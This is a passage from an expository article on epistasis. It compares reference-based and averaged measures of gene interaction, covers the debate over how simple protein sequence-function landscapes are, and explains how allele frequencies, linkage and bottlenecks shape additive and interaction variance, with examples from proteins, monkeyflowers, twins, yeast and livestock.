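| Effect of B | *f*(aB) − *f*(ab) | {[*f*(aB) − *f*(ab)] + [*f*(AB) − *f*(Ab)]} / 2 |
| Interaction | *f*(AB) − *f*(Ab) − *f*(aB) + *f*(ab) | the same |

For the trait that needs both A and B, the reference-based terms are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the averaged terms are 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Either list is enough to rebuild all four trait values. In the reference-based version, a genotype's value is the sum of the terms for the changes it carries. In the averaged version, it is

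*f* = *m* + (*E*A/2)*s*A + (*E*B/2)*s*B + (*ε*/4)*s*A*s*B

where *m* is the mean, *E*A and *E*B are the averaged effects, *ε* is the interaction coefficient, and each *s* is +1 if the genotype has the capital-letter allele and −1 if it doesn't. For AB this gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

Each averaged term is calculated by adding some of the trait values, subtracting the rest, and dividing by a constant. The plus and minus signs for all the terms form a Hadamard matrix, and the calculation is a weighted Walsh-Hadamard transform. Poelwijk and colleagues compare the averaged version to a Fourier expansion, which describes a whole landscape, and the reference-based version to a Taylor expansion, which describes the area around one point. Researchers also apply such expansions to the inputs of neural networks.

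At three or more sites, even the interaction between two of them depends on the reference. Poelwijk and colleagues illustrate the differences with a region of the protein PSD95 that binds a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. The mutation T-2F changes the peptide, and H372A and G330T change the protein. The trait is the free energy of binding in kilocalories per mole, and a lower value means tighter binding. From their measurements of all eight combinations, the effect of T-2F is:

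| Other mutations present | Effect of T-2F |
|---|---|
| None | +2.2 |
| G330T | −0.1 |
| H372A | −1.5 |
| Both | −2.2 |

T-2F weakens binding to the original protein (+2.2) but strengthens it when H372A is present. This is sign epistasis on the scale where independent effects should add, so no monotone rescaling can remove it. The average effect is −0.4. Poelwijk and colleagues argue that averages are more informative because they reflect how far an effect carries over to other proteins. On that view, T-2F is not a general determinant of binding. But a mutation that never has any effect could also have an average near zero, and a biochemist who works with the original protein needs the value measured in that protein.

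The two expansions also differ in how much they attribute to interactions among many sites. Poelwijk and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on Shaker, a potassium channel that opens and closes a pore in the cell membrane. The 16 versions of the channel carry every combination of four mutations, and the trait is the free energy of opening the pore. The table gives the mean size of the terms they report. The last column, calculated from the averaged terms, gives the share of the variance among the 16 versions that each group of terms explains.

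| Terms | Reference-based size | Averaged size | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 6.9 | 1.6 | 52% |
| Pairs | 7.9 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Triples | 11.1 | 1.8 | 5% |
| All four | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19% |

Poelwijk and colleagues conclude from the sizes of the effects that the four sites act as one cooperative unit. The four-way interaction is about twelve times as large as a typical single effect, yet it accounts for less than half as much of the variance as the four single effects together. This is because the formula for rebuilding trait values divides a single effect by 2 but a four-way interaction by 16, so a large interaction can contribute little to the variance. Here, the interaction of 19.1 moves each version of the channel only 1.2 from the mean.

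### How simple protein landscapes are

This difference between size and variance is central to a dispute about proteins in general. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 datasets on combinations of mutations in proteins such as antibodies and enzymes. Each dataset covered at least 40% of the possible combinations, which numbered from 32 to 160,000 depending on the dataset.

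Their method, reference-free analysis, defines the effect of an amino acid as the mean trait value of all variants that contain it, minus the mean of all variants. Interactions are the remaining deviations for pairs, triples and so on. They also fitted an S-shaped curve with an upper and a lower limit, because an assay can register only a certain range of values. To test each model, they fitted it to part of a dataset and predicted the rest. The median share of variance that the models predicted was:

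| Terms in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 59% | 92% |
| Single effects and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Single effects, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

With the curve, single effects and pairs predicted at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. Strong interactions among three or more sites could have affected at most 2% of the variants in any dataset. Park and colleagues conclude that the rules connecting a protein's sequence to its function are simple, and that earlier studies overestimated epistasis, partly because they measured every effect from one reference sequence. When Park and colleagues used a reference-based expansion, calculating each term directly from individual variants, it predicted a median of less than 20% of the variance, even with triples included.

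Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply to an early version of the paper, object that this comparison is unfair. Most of the original studies had fitted a reference-based model to all the data at once by least squares, choosing the terms that minimize total squared error, rather than calculating terms from individual variants. Fitted this way, a reference-based model makes the same predictions as a reference-free model with interactions up to the same order. The terms have different values, but either set can be converted into the other.

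In a second preprint, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024), Park and colleagues accept that the models make identical predictions but deny that they therefore give the same explanation. Their example is again a trait that appears only when two changes are both present. Single effects explain none of the variance when measured from the genotype with neither change, and 67% when measured from the genotype with both. A least-squares fit of single effects explains 67% whichever reference the researcher chooses, so its terms are not the effects of mutating that reference. The fitted model also predicts a trait value of −1/4 for the genotype with neither change, whose actual value is 0.

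The two groups also disagree about whether interactions among many sites matter if they add little to the variance. Dupic and colleagues simulated a landscape in which three-way interactions had the same total size as single effects and pairwise interactions, but including them barely improved the predictions. They argue that such interactions can still determine which mutations evolution can accumulate, and in which order. Park and colleagues reply that estimates of these interactions are unreliable. In one of their simulations, a small amount of measurement noise produced estimates of five-way interactions that were larger than all the others, although the true values were zero.

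This is a good reason to distrust the size of a high-order term on its own, but there is still some evidence for high-order interactions. For one antibody dataset, Dupic and colleagues found that a model with interactions among up to five sites predicted variants left out of the fitting better than simpler models did, which noise alone would not normally cause. The improvement was small, so the finding is compatible with Park and colleagues' claim about variance.

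Researchers also disagree about the curve. In many of the 20 datasets, the trait is a free energy of binding, and the effects of mutations on it should add without a curve. Dupic and colleagues simulated 12 sites with single effects, four pairwise interactions and no curve. When they plotted the true values against an additive model's predictions, the points still bent, so a researcher could have mistaken the interactions for a curve. In real antibody data, they found that variants bunched at the top or bottom of the range often shared particular mutations, which suggests that something other than the assay's limits caused the bunching.

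Park and colleagues answer that measurement limits affect free energies too. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the variants were at the lower limit, and the curve raised the variance explained by single effects from 1% to 97%. They also report simulations in which fitting the curve and the interactions together did not hide real interactions. These results support including a curve when the aim is prediction, but they don't establish what the curve represents in a particular protein, since a curve can improve predictions by standing in for specific interactions. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the assay's response directly wherever possible, which would help to show whether the curve reflects that response or specific interactions.

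Both groups studied small parts of proteins. No dataset varied more than 16 sites, and 12 of the 20 datasets allowed only two amino acids at each site. A typical protein domain, a part that folds on its own, has about 150 sites, and even two options at each would make more than 10^45 combinations. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that most of these would not function, so an average over all of them would mean little. Newer methods are meant to estimate interactions from a sample of combinations. The software *MoCHI* can fit averaged terms while keeping only a few, and *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships* uses a neural network designed to isolate interactions among more than two sites. The journal *eLife* judged that paper's evidence "solid" that such interactions can play key roles in protein function.

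Interactions also matter more for some traits than for others, even within one set of variants. *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* measured how tightly variants of an antibody bind three versions of the coronavirus spike protein. Epistasis explained 22% of the variation in binding to the BA.1 version, but only 10% for the original Wuhan version and 9% for BA.4. These figures come from a laboratory library in which every variant counts equally, however rare it would be in nature.

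## Statistical epistasis as a share of population variance

Statistical epistasis is the part of a population's genetic variance left over after geneticists have fitted additive and dominance effects. Functional epistasis depends only on the trait value of each genotype, while statistical epistasis also depends on how common each genotype is. The same interaction between two genes can therefore account for much of the variation in one population and almost none in another.

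### Fitting the best sum

Fisher's procedure takes the trait value and frequency of every genotype and fits a sum of single-allele effects to the trait values. The fit minimises the squared error averaged over organisms, not over genotypes, so a genotype carried by half the population counts fifty times as much as one carried by 1%.

The fit is simple if alleles at different loci occur independently. In a haploid population, the average effect of A is then the mean trait value of carriers of A minus that of carriers of a. An organism's fitted value is the population mean, adjusted up or down for each allele it carries. The variance of these fitted values is the additive variance, *V*A, which Wilkins and colleagues describe as the maximum variance a linear model can produce.

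In a diploid population, the geneticist next corrects each locus for dominance. The variance of these corrections is the dominance variance, *V*D. Whatever the single loci still fail to explain is the interaction variance, *V*I, so the total genetic variance is

*V*G = *V*A + *V*D + *V*I

Because the additive effects are fitted first, they capture all the variation that a sum of gene effects can explain, including part of the variation that interactions produce.

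The variance of the trait itself, *V*P, also includes differences due to the environment. Narrow-sense heritability, the *h*² of the breeder's equation, is *V*A/*V*P, and broad-sense heritability is *V*G/*V*P.

### One trait in three populations

Consider again the trait that is 1 if a haploid organism carries both A and B, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* and *q* be the frequencies of A and B, and suppose the two loci are independent.

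Organisms with both alleles make up a share *pq* of the population, so the mean is *pq*. The variance of a trait that can only be 0 or 1 is its mean times one minus its mean, which gives

*V*G = *pq*(1 − *pq*)

Among carriers of A, a share *q* also carries B, so their mean is *q*. Carriers of a never have the trait, so their mean is 0. The average effect of A is therefore *q*, the frequency of the other allele, and the average effect of B is *p*. Whether an organism carries A has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and multiplying by an effect of *q* multiplies that variance by *q*². Adding the same term for the other locus gives

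*V*A = *p*(1 − *p*)*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)*p*²

Subtracting this from the total leaves

*V*I = *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)

A haploid organism has no heterozygotes, so there is no dominance variance. For three populations in which A and B are equally common, the results are:

| | *p* = *q* = 0.1 | *p* = *q* = 0.5 | *p* = *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.1875 | 0.1539 |
| Additive variance | 0.0018 | 0.1250 | 0.1458 |
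| Interaction variance | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 |
| Additive share | 18% | 67% | 95% |

The genes act the same way in all three populations, with an interaction coefficient of 1, and only the allele frequencies differ. Where B has a frequency of 0.9, replacing a with A produces the trait in nine organisms out of ten, so A seems to contribute almost independently of B. Where B has a frequency of 0.1, the same replacement has no effect in nine organisms out of ten.

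The interaction variance is the same in the first and last populations, but the additive variance is 81 times as large in the last, so the additive share is larger there. If A and B each added 1 to a trait regardless of the other, the additive variance would be 0.18 in both populations, and the interaction variance would be 0 at any frequency.

The fitted values show what the sum gets wrong. Each cell gives the fitted value, followed by the share of the population that has the genotype:

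| Genotype | Actual value | *p* = *q* = 0.1 | *p* = *q* = 0.5 | *p* = *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | −0.01 (81%) | −0.25 (25%) | −0.81 (1%) |
| Ab or aB | 0 | 0.09 (9% each) | 0.25 (25% each) | 0.09 (9% each) |
| AB | 1 | 0.19 (1%) | 0.75 (25%) | 0.99 (81%) |

In the population with the 95% additive share, the fitted value for ab is −0.81, although the actual value is 0. The error hardly affects the fit because only one organism in a hundred has this genotype. The same sum would give large errors in a population where ab is common.

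Heritability also changes with allele frequency. Suppose environmental differences add a variance of 0.0625 in each population. Narrow-sense heritability is then 2.5% when both alleles have a frequency of 0.1, 50% at 0.5, and 67% at 0.9. A breeder who measured it in the first population would expect selection to achieve very little, but selection would gradually make both alleles more common and so raise heritability. The interaction would therefore contribute to the breeder's progress, even though the breeder's equation includes only additive variance.

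### Dominance follows the same arithmetic

A recessive trait appears only in individuals that carry the recessive allele on both chromosomes. If mating is random, the calculation is the same as for the trait that needs both A and B, with the two chromosomes in place of the two loci. The additive share is again 18%, 67% or 95% when the recessive allele has a frequency of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, but the rest is dominance variance instead of interaction variance.

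In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) explain why the additive share is so high when the dominant allele, C, is rare. Nearly every individual is then Cc or cc, and a straight line fits two groups perfectly, so counting copies of C explains almost all of the differences. If the recessive allele is rare instead, most individuals are CC or Cc, which have the same value. All of the variance then comes from the few cc individuals, which a straight line fits badly.

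### A trait with no average effects

In the previous example, A never lowers the trait, so its average effect is positive in any population where B occurs. Interactions can also make an allele's effects cancel out completely. Suppose a haploid organism has the value +1 if its two loci match (AB or ab) and −1 if they don't (Ab or aB). Replacing a with A then raises the value by 2 next to B and lowers it by 2 next to b.

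The average effect of A is therefore 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 2(2*q* − 1). If both alleles have a frequency of 0.5, the average effect of each is 0, so the additive share is 0% even though the two loci together determine the trait completely. A genome-wide association study that tested the loci one at a time would find no association at either, however large its sample.

If both alleles have a frequency of 0.9, the average effect of each is +1.6. The additive variance is 0.4608 out of a total of 0.5904, or 78%. The share is the same if both have a frequency of 0.1, but the average effect of each is then −1.6. Studies would therefore correctly find that A raises the trait in the first population and lowers it in the second.

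Hill and colleagues work out a diploid version of this model in which the double homozygotes BBCC and bbcc have the highest value, BBcc and bbCC have the lowest, and every genotype with at least one heterozygous locus is midway between them. If both loci have the same allele frequency, the additive share is 88% at a frequency of 0.1, 69% at 0.2, 43% at 0.3, 14% at 0.4 and 0% at 0.5.

### What belongs to genotypes and what to populations

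Both haploid examples follow from two formulas. If *ε* is the interaction coefficient, then

average effect of A = effect of A next to b + *q* × *ε*

*V*I = *ε*² × *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)

The interaction coefficient is a property of the genotypes, and someone could measure it with one organism of each. The average effect and the interaction variance also depend on *p* and *q*, which are properties of a population. Cheverud and Routman drew this distinction in *Epistasis and Its Contribution to Genetic Variance Components* (1995) and proposed a way to measure functional epistasis, which they called physiological epistasis, separately from its effect on the interaction variance.

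If the interaction variance is above 0 in any population, *ε* is not 0 and the two genes must interact on the scale of measurement. But a strong interaction can produce a small interaction variance, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) is never more than 1/16 and gets close to 0 when either locus has a rare allele.

A large additive variance is an even weaker guide to how genes act, because the interaction coefficient is part of the average effect. For the trait that needs both alleles, A has no effect when paired with b, so its average effect comes entirely from *q* × *ε*. In the last population, the additive share is 95% even though neither allele has an effect without the other. Geneticists still disagree about what can be concluded from a large additive share in real traits.

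With more than two loci, interactions of every order can contribute to average effects. In *Effects of Genetic Drift on Variance Components*, Barton and Turelli (2004) derive the general rule, by which a three-way interaction changes the measured pairwise interactions and the average effects when allele frequencies change, but doesn't create interactions among four loci. In the breeding populations simulated in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, functional epistasis generated almost 50% of the variation in genetic value, but interaction variance was only 5% of the genetic variance. Much of the variation generated by epistasis was therefore counted in other variance components.

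### When loci are not independent

The formulas so far assume that an organism's allele at one locus doesn't help predict its allele at the other. When this assumption fails, the loci are in linkage disequilibrium. This is common among loci close together on a chromosome, because organisms tend to inherit nearby alleles together.

In an extreme case, a population contains only the genotypes AB and ab. For the trait that needs both alleles, all AB organisms have the value 1 and all ab organisms have 0. An additive model predicts these values perfectly, so the interaction variance is 0. But the data can't show whether A adds 1 and B nothing, B adds 1 and A nothing, or each adds half. Hill and colleagues describe the same loss of interaction variance in their diploid model, where complete linkage disequilibrium turns it into dominance variance.

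Viana and Garcia (2022), in *Significance of linkage disequilibrium and epistasis on genetic variances*, simulated populations in which 30% or 100% of the genes interacted. Ten generations of random crossing broke up most of the associations between loci. The additive variance fell by 28% to 70%, while the interaction variances changed by at most 13%. Interactions therefore accounted for a larger share of the variance, although the genes acted as before. The additive variance was still the largest component in every simulation except for one set of highly inbred populations, in which all the genes formed pairs and either gene in a pair could produce the same effect as both together.

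### Interacting loci in a wildflower

Applying the formulas to real genes requires the trait value of every combination of genotypes, which is laborious to obtain. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, obtained these values for pairs of seven loci that affect the flowers of the yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, all from one natural population in Oregon. They bred plants that differed at two of the loci but were otherwise nearly identical, and grew all nine diploid genotypes for 11 of the 21 possible pairs. They measured flower width, the length of the pistil (the female organ), the distance between the male and female parts, and days to first flowering.

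All four traits showed epistasis, and the interactions were typically about as large as the effects of single loci. Monnahan and Kelly then calculated the variance that these loci would produce under 200 sets of randomly chosen allele frequencies. On average, about 60% to 80% of the genetic variance was additive, depending on the trait.

The additive variance in these plants depended partly on interactions between loci. Compared with a calculation that used only the effects of single loci, including the interactions raised the average additive variance for pistil length from 0.08 to 0.14 and lowered it for flower width from 0.29 to 0.23. The average effect of a locus depended strongly on the allele frequencies at the other loci, and in one case including the interactions reversed its direction.

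In this calculation, Monnahan and Kelly assumed that the ten untested pairs of loci did not interact and that there were no interactions among three or more loci. They also had to correct for measurement error, which inflates variance on average because variance is calculated from squared effects. Before the correction, the additive share was 45% to 60%, so studies that don't correct for error may overstate the contribution of interactions.

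### How a bottleneck turns interaction variance into additive variance

Random changes in allele frequencies, called genetic drift, can also be enough to turn interaction variance into additive variance. Drift is strong in a bottleneck, a sharp fall in population size such as when a few individuals found a new colony. Drift removes genetic variation on average, so a bottleneck should reduce the additive variance of a trait whose gene effects simply add together. In several experiments, however, the estimated additive variance rose after a bottleneck.

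The trait that depends on whether two loci match shows how this can happen. Suppose that both alleles have a frequency of 0.5 in a large haploid population, so that the total variance is 1 and none of it is additive. Two individuals drawn at random found a colony, which grows and interbreeds until the loci are independent again. At each locus, there is a 1/2 chance that the founders carry the same allele, in which case the colony has lost the other one. There are three possible outcomes:

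| Loci that still vary | Chance | Additive variance | Interaction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing a with A always adds 2 in a colony where every organism carries B, and always subtracts 2 where every organism carries b. In both cases, the variation at the first locus is entirely additive. The interaction between the genes is unchanged, but the colony no longer contains the genotypes that would reveal it. On average over many colonies, the additive variance rises from 0 to 0.5, while the total falls from 1 to 0.75. Selection for a higher trait value would favour A in some colonies and a in others.

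Barton and Turelli derive a general formula for the expected additive variance of a haploid population after a bottleneck. For pairwise interactions, it is

(1 − *F*)(*V*A + 2*F* × *V*I)

where *V*A and *V*I are the variances before the bottleneck and *F* is the expected share of genetic diversity lost at each locus. Two haploid founders give *F* = 1/2, so the formula yields 0.5 for the matching trait, as in the table. For the trait that needs both A and B, the outcome depends on the initial frequencies. If both are 0.1, the expected additive variance rises from 0.0018 to about 0.0050. If both are 0.9, it falls from 0.1458 to 0.0770, only slightly above the 0.0729 expected if there were no interaction variance to convert.

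For diploid organisms without dominance, the term 2*F* becomes 4*F*. Two diploid founders carry four copies of each locus, which gives *F* = 1/4 and an expected additive variance of 0.75 × (*V*A + *V*I). Three quarters of the interaction variance therefore becomes additive, a share that Goodnight (1988), in *Epistasis and the Effect of Founder Events on the Additive Genetic Variance*, had already given as the maximum for two founders. Under this formula, the additive variance rises only if the interaction variance is more than a third of the additive variance before the bottleneck. Otherwise, the loss of diversity removes at least as much additive variance as the conversion adds.

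In *Epistasis as a Source of Increased Additive Genetic Variance at Population Bottlenecks*, Cheverud and Routman (1996) examined interactions that involve dominance as well, and found that all forms of epistasis increase the average additive variance. Their analysis was numerical and used only intermediate starting frequencies, where interaction variance tends to be large.

It is hard to show in living populations that epistasis increases additive variance after a bottleneck. Barton and Turelli discuss a 1999 experiment in which Cheverud and colleagues kept 55 populations of mice at four individuals each for four generations. The average additive variance was 75% larger than additive effects would predict, and about the same as in control populations that had not gone through a bottleneck. The result is consistent with epistasis, but dominance could also explain it, because a rare recessive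 allele contributes little additive variance unless a bottleneck happens to make it common. Barton and Turelli conclude that experiments up to that time could not distinguish the two causes. Drift can also raise the additive variance of a single population by chance, even when all effects are additive.

They also doubt that such increases matter much for evolution. Many recessive alleles are rare because they are harmful, so selection would soon remove the extra variance they supply. Most populations already have enough heritable variation to adapt, so a temporary increase would make little long-term difference. In *Will population bottlenecks and multilocus epistasis increase additive genetic variance?*, Turelli and Barton (2006) analysed nearly all the models with many interacting loci that had produced the effect in simulations. They judged large increases due to epistasis unlikely in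 biologically plausible cases, partly because interactions among many loci contribute substantially only after a population has lost more than half its diversity.

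## What mostly additive variance does and does not show

Many geneticists have argued from the size of the additive variance that interactions between genes matter little for quantitative traits. The argument runs:

1. Most genetic variance is additive.
2. Additive variance determines how closely relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to selection.
3. Geneticists can therefore ignore interactions.

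Mostly additive genetic variance supports the claim that breeders can leave interactions out when they predict the next generation. It gives much weaker support to the claim that genes mostly act independently, so that an allele does much the same thing in everyone who carries it.

### Evidence from animals and twins

Hill and colleagues assembled the evidence that most genetic variance is additive. They could rarely use direct estimates of interaction variance, because it contributes little to the resemblance between relatives. Half-siblings, for example, share a quarter of the additive variance but only a sixteenth of the variance from pairwise interactions.

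They relied instead on upper limits. Traits such as carcass fatness in livestock and the fat content of cow's milk typically have a narrow-sense heritability of about 0.5. Dominance, all interactions and the environment must together account for the other half of the variance. This limit is loose for less heritable traits, such as those related to survival and reproduction, whose heritability averaged 0.26 in experimental animals.

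Repeated measurements of the same individual give a tighter limit on interaction variance. Their correlation, called the repeatability, reflects all the genetic variance plus any lasting effects of the environment. If it is only slightly higher than the narrow-sense heritability, interaction variance can only be small. By this reasoning, additive variance makes up about 80% of the genetic variance in the number of bristles on a fruit fly's abdomen. It also makes up most of the genetic variance in the litter size of pigs, although that trait has a low heritability.

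Hill and colleagues used twin data for humans. Identical twins share all their genetic variance, while fraternal twins share on average half of the additive variance and a quarter of the variance from dominance or pairwise interactions. If twins resembled each other only because of additive effects, the correlation between identical twins would be twice the correlation between fraternal twins. Across 86 traits from Australian twin studies, the average correlations were 0.58 and 0.29. For the 42 traits that clinicians had measured, such as blood pressure and height, they were 0.67 and 0.35.

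This pattern is what additive variance would produce, but other combinations can produce it too. Interactions push the identical-twin correlation above twice the fraternal one, and a shared family environment pushes it below. In this invented trait, the two cancel:

| Source of variance | Share of total | Contribution to identical-twin correlation | Contribution to fraternal-twin correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
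| Additive effects | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise interactions | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shared family environment | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A third of the genetic variance comes from interactions, yet the correlations fit a purely additive trait. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that two correlations can't identify three or more sources of variance without further assumptions. They think the opposing influences are unlikely to cancel by chance. That is reasonable for a collection of traits but less reassuring for any one of them.

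Researchers can largely avoid the problem of shared family environments by studying unrelated people and measuring their genetic similarity from DNA. In 2015, Zhu and colleagues used this approach and found that dominance contributed little to the variance of several human traits. Their finding supports the twin evidence on dominance, but it does not measure interactions between loci.

### Why rare alleles make variance additive

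Evidence that genetic variance is mostly additive seems to conflict with the many gene interactions found in experiments. Hill and colleagues explain this conflict with the allele frequencies in natural populations. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and most mutations disappear or stay rare. Without selection, the distribution of allele frequencies is therefore U-shaped, with many alleles very rare or very common and few in between.

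At such frequencies, the loci with the smallest additive share of variance often contribute little to the total. For example, two loci might each have complete dominance and a difference of 2 units between homozygotes. If the dominant allele has a frequency of 0.1 at the first locus, the variance there is 0.62, of which 95% is additive. If it has a frequency of 0.9 at the second, the variance there is only 0.04, of which 18% is additive. Together, 90% of their variance is additive, although neither locus acts additively.

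Hill and colleagues calculated the expected additive share for several patterns of gene action:

| Gene action | All alleles at frequency 0.5 | All frequencies equally likely | U-shaped, population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dominance at one locus | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Trait depends on whether two loci match | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| Trait needs a dominant allele at both of two loci | 57% | 67% | 76% |
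| A dominant allele at either of two loci is enough | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| A dominant allele at any of 100 loci is enough | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the additive share can be small even when alleles are rare. Hill and colleagues reject such extreme models for real traits because the models would leave almost no heritability, and because traits usually respond steadily to selection. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on the observed resemblance between relatives, not only on theory.

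It also depends on selection not keeping interacting alleles common. Hall and Ebert (2013), in *The genetics of infectious disease susceptibility*, describe a possible exception in some models, where parasites adapt to the most common host genotypes and hosts with rare genotypes gain an advantage. This can maintain several resistance alleles in a population and make interactions between them more important. But Hall and Ebert also warn that much of the evidence for such interactions comes from crosses between resistant and susceptible strains, which bring alleles to a frequency of about 0.5 even if they were rare in nature.

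If allele frequencies explain the small interaction variance, there should be more non-additive variance in crosses between inbred lines than in freely pollinated populations. Hill and colleagues looked for this difference in maize. Additive variance averaged 57% of the combined additive and dominance variance in freely pollinated populations and 50% in the crosses. The difference is in the predicted direction, but they judged the comparison inconclusive.

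The allele-frequency theory gives a reason to expect mostly additive variance even when genes interact. If many kinds of interaction produce such variance, observing it does little to rule them out, so it is weaker evidence of additive gene action.

### Fitting dominance or interactions first

*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) more directly challenges inferring additive gene action from additive variance. Additive variance is large partly because geneticists fit additive effects first, so Huang and Mackay tested the opposite order.

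The usual additive model codes the three genotypes at a locus as 0, 1 and 2, the number of copies of one allele. Huang and Mackay's alternative codes them as 0, 2 and 2, as if that allele were completely dominant. Suppose the locus is additive, with true trait values of 0, 1 and 2, and both alleles have a frequency of 0.5. The heterozygote is then twice as common as either homozygote, and the total variance is 0.5. The best fit with the dominance coding predicts values of 0, 4/3 and 4/3, which have a variance of 1/3. A geneticist who fitted dominance first would attribute two thirds of the variance to dominance, although the locus has none.

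If *q* is the frequency of the allele that the model treats as recessive, the share of an additive locus's variance that the dominance coding captures is

2*q* / (1 + *q*)

A dominant coding captures 95% of the variance at a completely additive locus when *q*, the frequency of the allele coded as recessive, is 0.9. It captures 67% when *q* is 0.5 and 18% when *q* is 0.1. An additive coding captures the same shares at a completely dominant locus, because each share is the squared correlation between the two codings, which doesn't depend on which coding is correct. A large share is therefore weak evidence that either model describes the locus correctly.

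Huang and Mackay also constructed an interaction coding, which multiplies the codes of two loci. They simulated traits affected by 1,000 loci in 5,000 individuals, with a U-shaped distribution of allele frequencies. Each simulated trait had only additive effects, only dominant loci or only pairwise interactions. The additive, dominance and interaction codings each almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, even when the coding did not match how the trait was simulated.

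They then analysed the heights of 5,497 unrelated people of European ancestry. For the dominance coding, they assumed the rarer allele at every SNP was recessive. For the interaction coding, they paired SNPs at random. Both codings explained a substantial share of the variance in height, and both estimates were larger than the additive one. There was no reason to think the randomly paired SNPs interact. A likely explanation is that such analyses test whether genetically similar people have similar heights, and people who share more alleles also tend to share more pairs of alleles.

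The first two steps of the original argument still hold. Additive variance, as geneticists usually define it, is large, and it predicts the resemblance between relatives and the short-term response to selection. Huang and Mackay say that their alternative codings have no practical use. The additive coding was also the most successful when it was wrong, probably because it doesn't require knowing which allele is dominant or which loci interact. But a large additive component doesn't show that interactions are rare or unimportant. By the same reasoning, the height data would show that additive effects are unimportant.

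This doesn't show that interactions are common, either. Huang and Mackay conclude that geneticists have to identify the loci and test how they act.

### A yeast cross with equally common alleles

A cross between a laboratory strain of yeast and a vineyard strain comes closer to such a test. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) genotyped 4,390 offspring of this cross and measured 20 growth traits, each at least twice. At nearly every locus where the parents differ, about half of the offspring inherit each parent's allele.

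Interactions have the best chance of producing interaction variance when both alleles at each locus have a frequency of 0.5. Equal frequencies also remove a difficulty that Huang and Mackay identified. At these frequencies, the product coding for interactions is uncorrelated with the additive coding, so the order of fitting makes no difference and interactions coded this way can't absorb variance from additive effects.

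The medians across the 20 traits were:

| Source | Median share of trait variance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects | 43.3% | 8.6–70.4% |
| Pairwise interactions | 9.2% | 2.2–21.2% |
| Other consistent differences between strains | 8.8% | 0.05–21.4% |

The last row may include interactions among three or more loci, as well as experimental effects that made a strain's measurements resemble each other. For every trait, interaction variance was at most half the additive variance. The team favoured traits that had shown a large gap between total and additive genetic variance in earlier work, so the interaction share may be higher here than for yeast traits in general.

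Even in this cross, the additive variance includes some effects of interactions. If a trait appears only when two alleles are both present, then at equal frequencies a third of its genetic variance is interaction variance and the rest is additive. In the yeast data, pairwise interactions account for about 18% of the sum of the median additive and median pairwise contributions. From these totals alone, about half of that variance could come from pairs of alleles that have no effect without each other.

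The largest additive effects are unlikely to come from alleles that need one particular partner at another locus. In such a pair, each locus has as much additive variance as the pair has interaction variance. Bloom and colleagues found 46 additive effects that each explained more than 5% of a trait's variance, including one that explained 26%, but the largest interaction explained only 3.3%. Many weaker interactions could still modify the large effects.

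The team also searched for interactions between all pairs of loci and found 205. Both loci also had detectable additive effects in 153 of these pairs, and neither locus did in only 16. Interactions between loci with no detectable additive effects therefore seem to be rare in this cross. Bloom and colleagues caution that genes may still interact at the molecular level even when interactions explain little of the variance. The cross also contains only the variants that differ between two strains, so a cross between other strains could give different results.

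### Selection over many generations

Additive variance predicts the response to selection most reliably over one generation, because parents pass on single alleles. James Crow applied this argument to selection on traits with many loci in *On epistasis: why it is unimportant in polygenic directional selection* (2010). According to Huang and Mackay, his conclusion rests on the observation that most genetic variation is additive.

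The argument plausibly extends beyond one generation. If allele frequencies change as slowly as the infinitesimal model implies, average effects also change slowly, even if they depend on interactions, so a breeder can re-estimate them before they are badly out of date. Artificial selection has also tended to produce steady responses, which would be surprising if interactions kept changing the additive variance by large amounts.

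The argument weakens as changes in allele frequency accumulate. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* simulated 50 generations of livestock breeding for a trait affected by 2,000 loci, with a pattern of interactions copied from yeast. The best fifth of the animals became parents in each generation. Functional epistasis was abundant, but the genetic variance at the start was 62% additive, 33% due to dominance and only 5% due to interactions. Interactions would seem unimportant from these shares alone.

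In simulations where loci interacted and breeders selected animals using both DNA and each animal's own performance, the average effects of the loci that still varied after 50 generations had a correlation of only 0.45 with their original values. The correlation was 0.94 with dominance but no interactions between loci, and about 0.95 when loci interacted but parents were chosen at random, so selection caused most of the change by altering allele frequencies. After 10 generations of selection, the correlation was still about 0.90. Estimates of average effects therefore remained useful for several generations but not indefinitely.

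The interactions also changed which breeding method worked best in the long run. Genomic selection that included each animal's own performance produced the most progress at first, but after 50 generations selection on performance alone had produced more, partly because it preserved more genetic variance. The interaction strengths in this simulation were assumed, so it shows how interactions can affect long-term breeding, but not how much they do in actual livestock.

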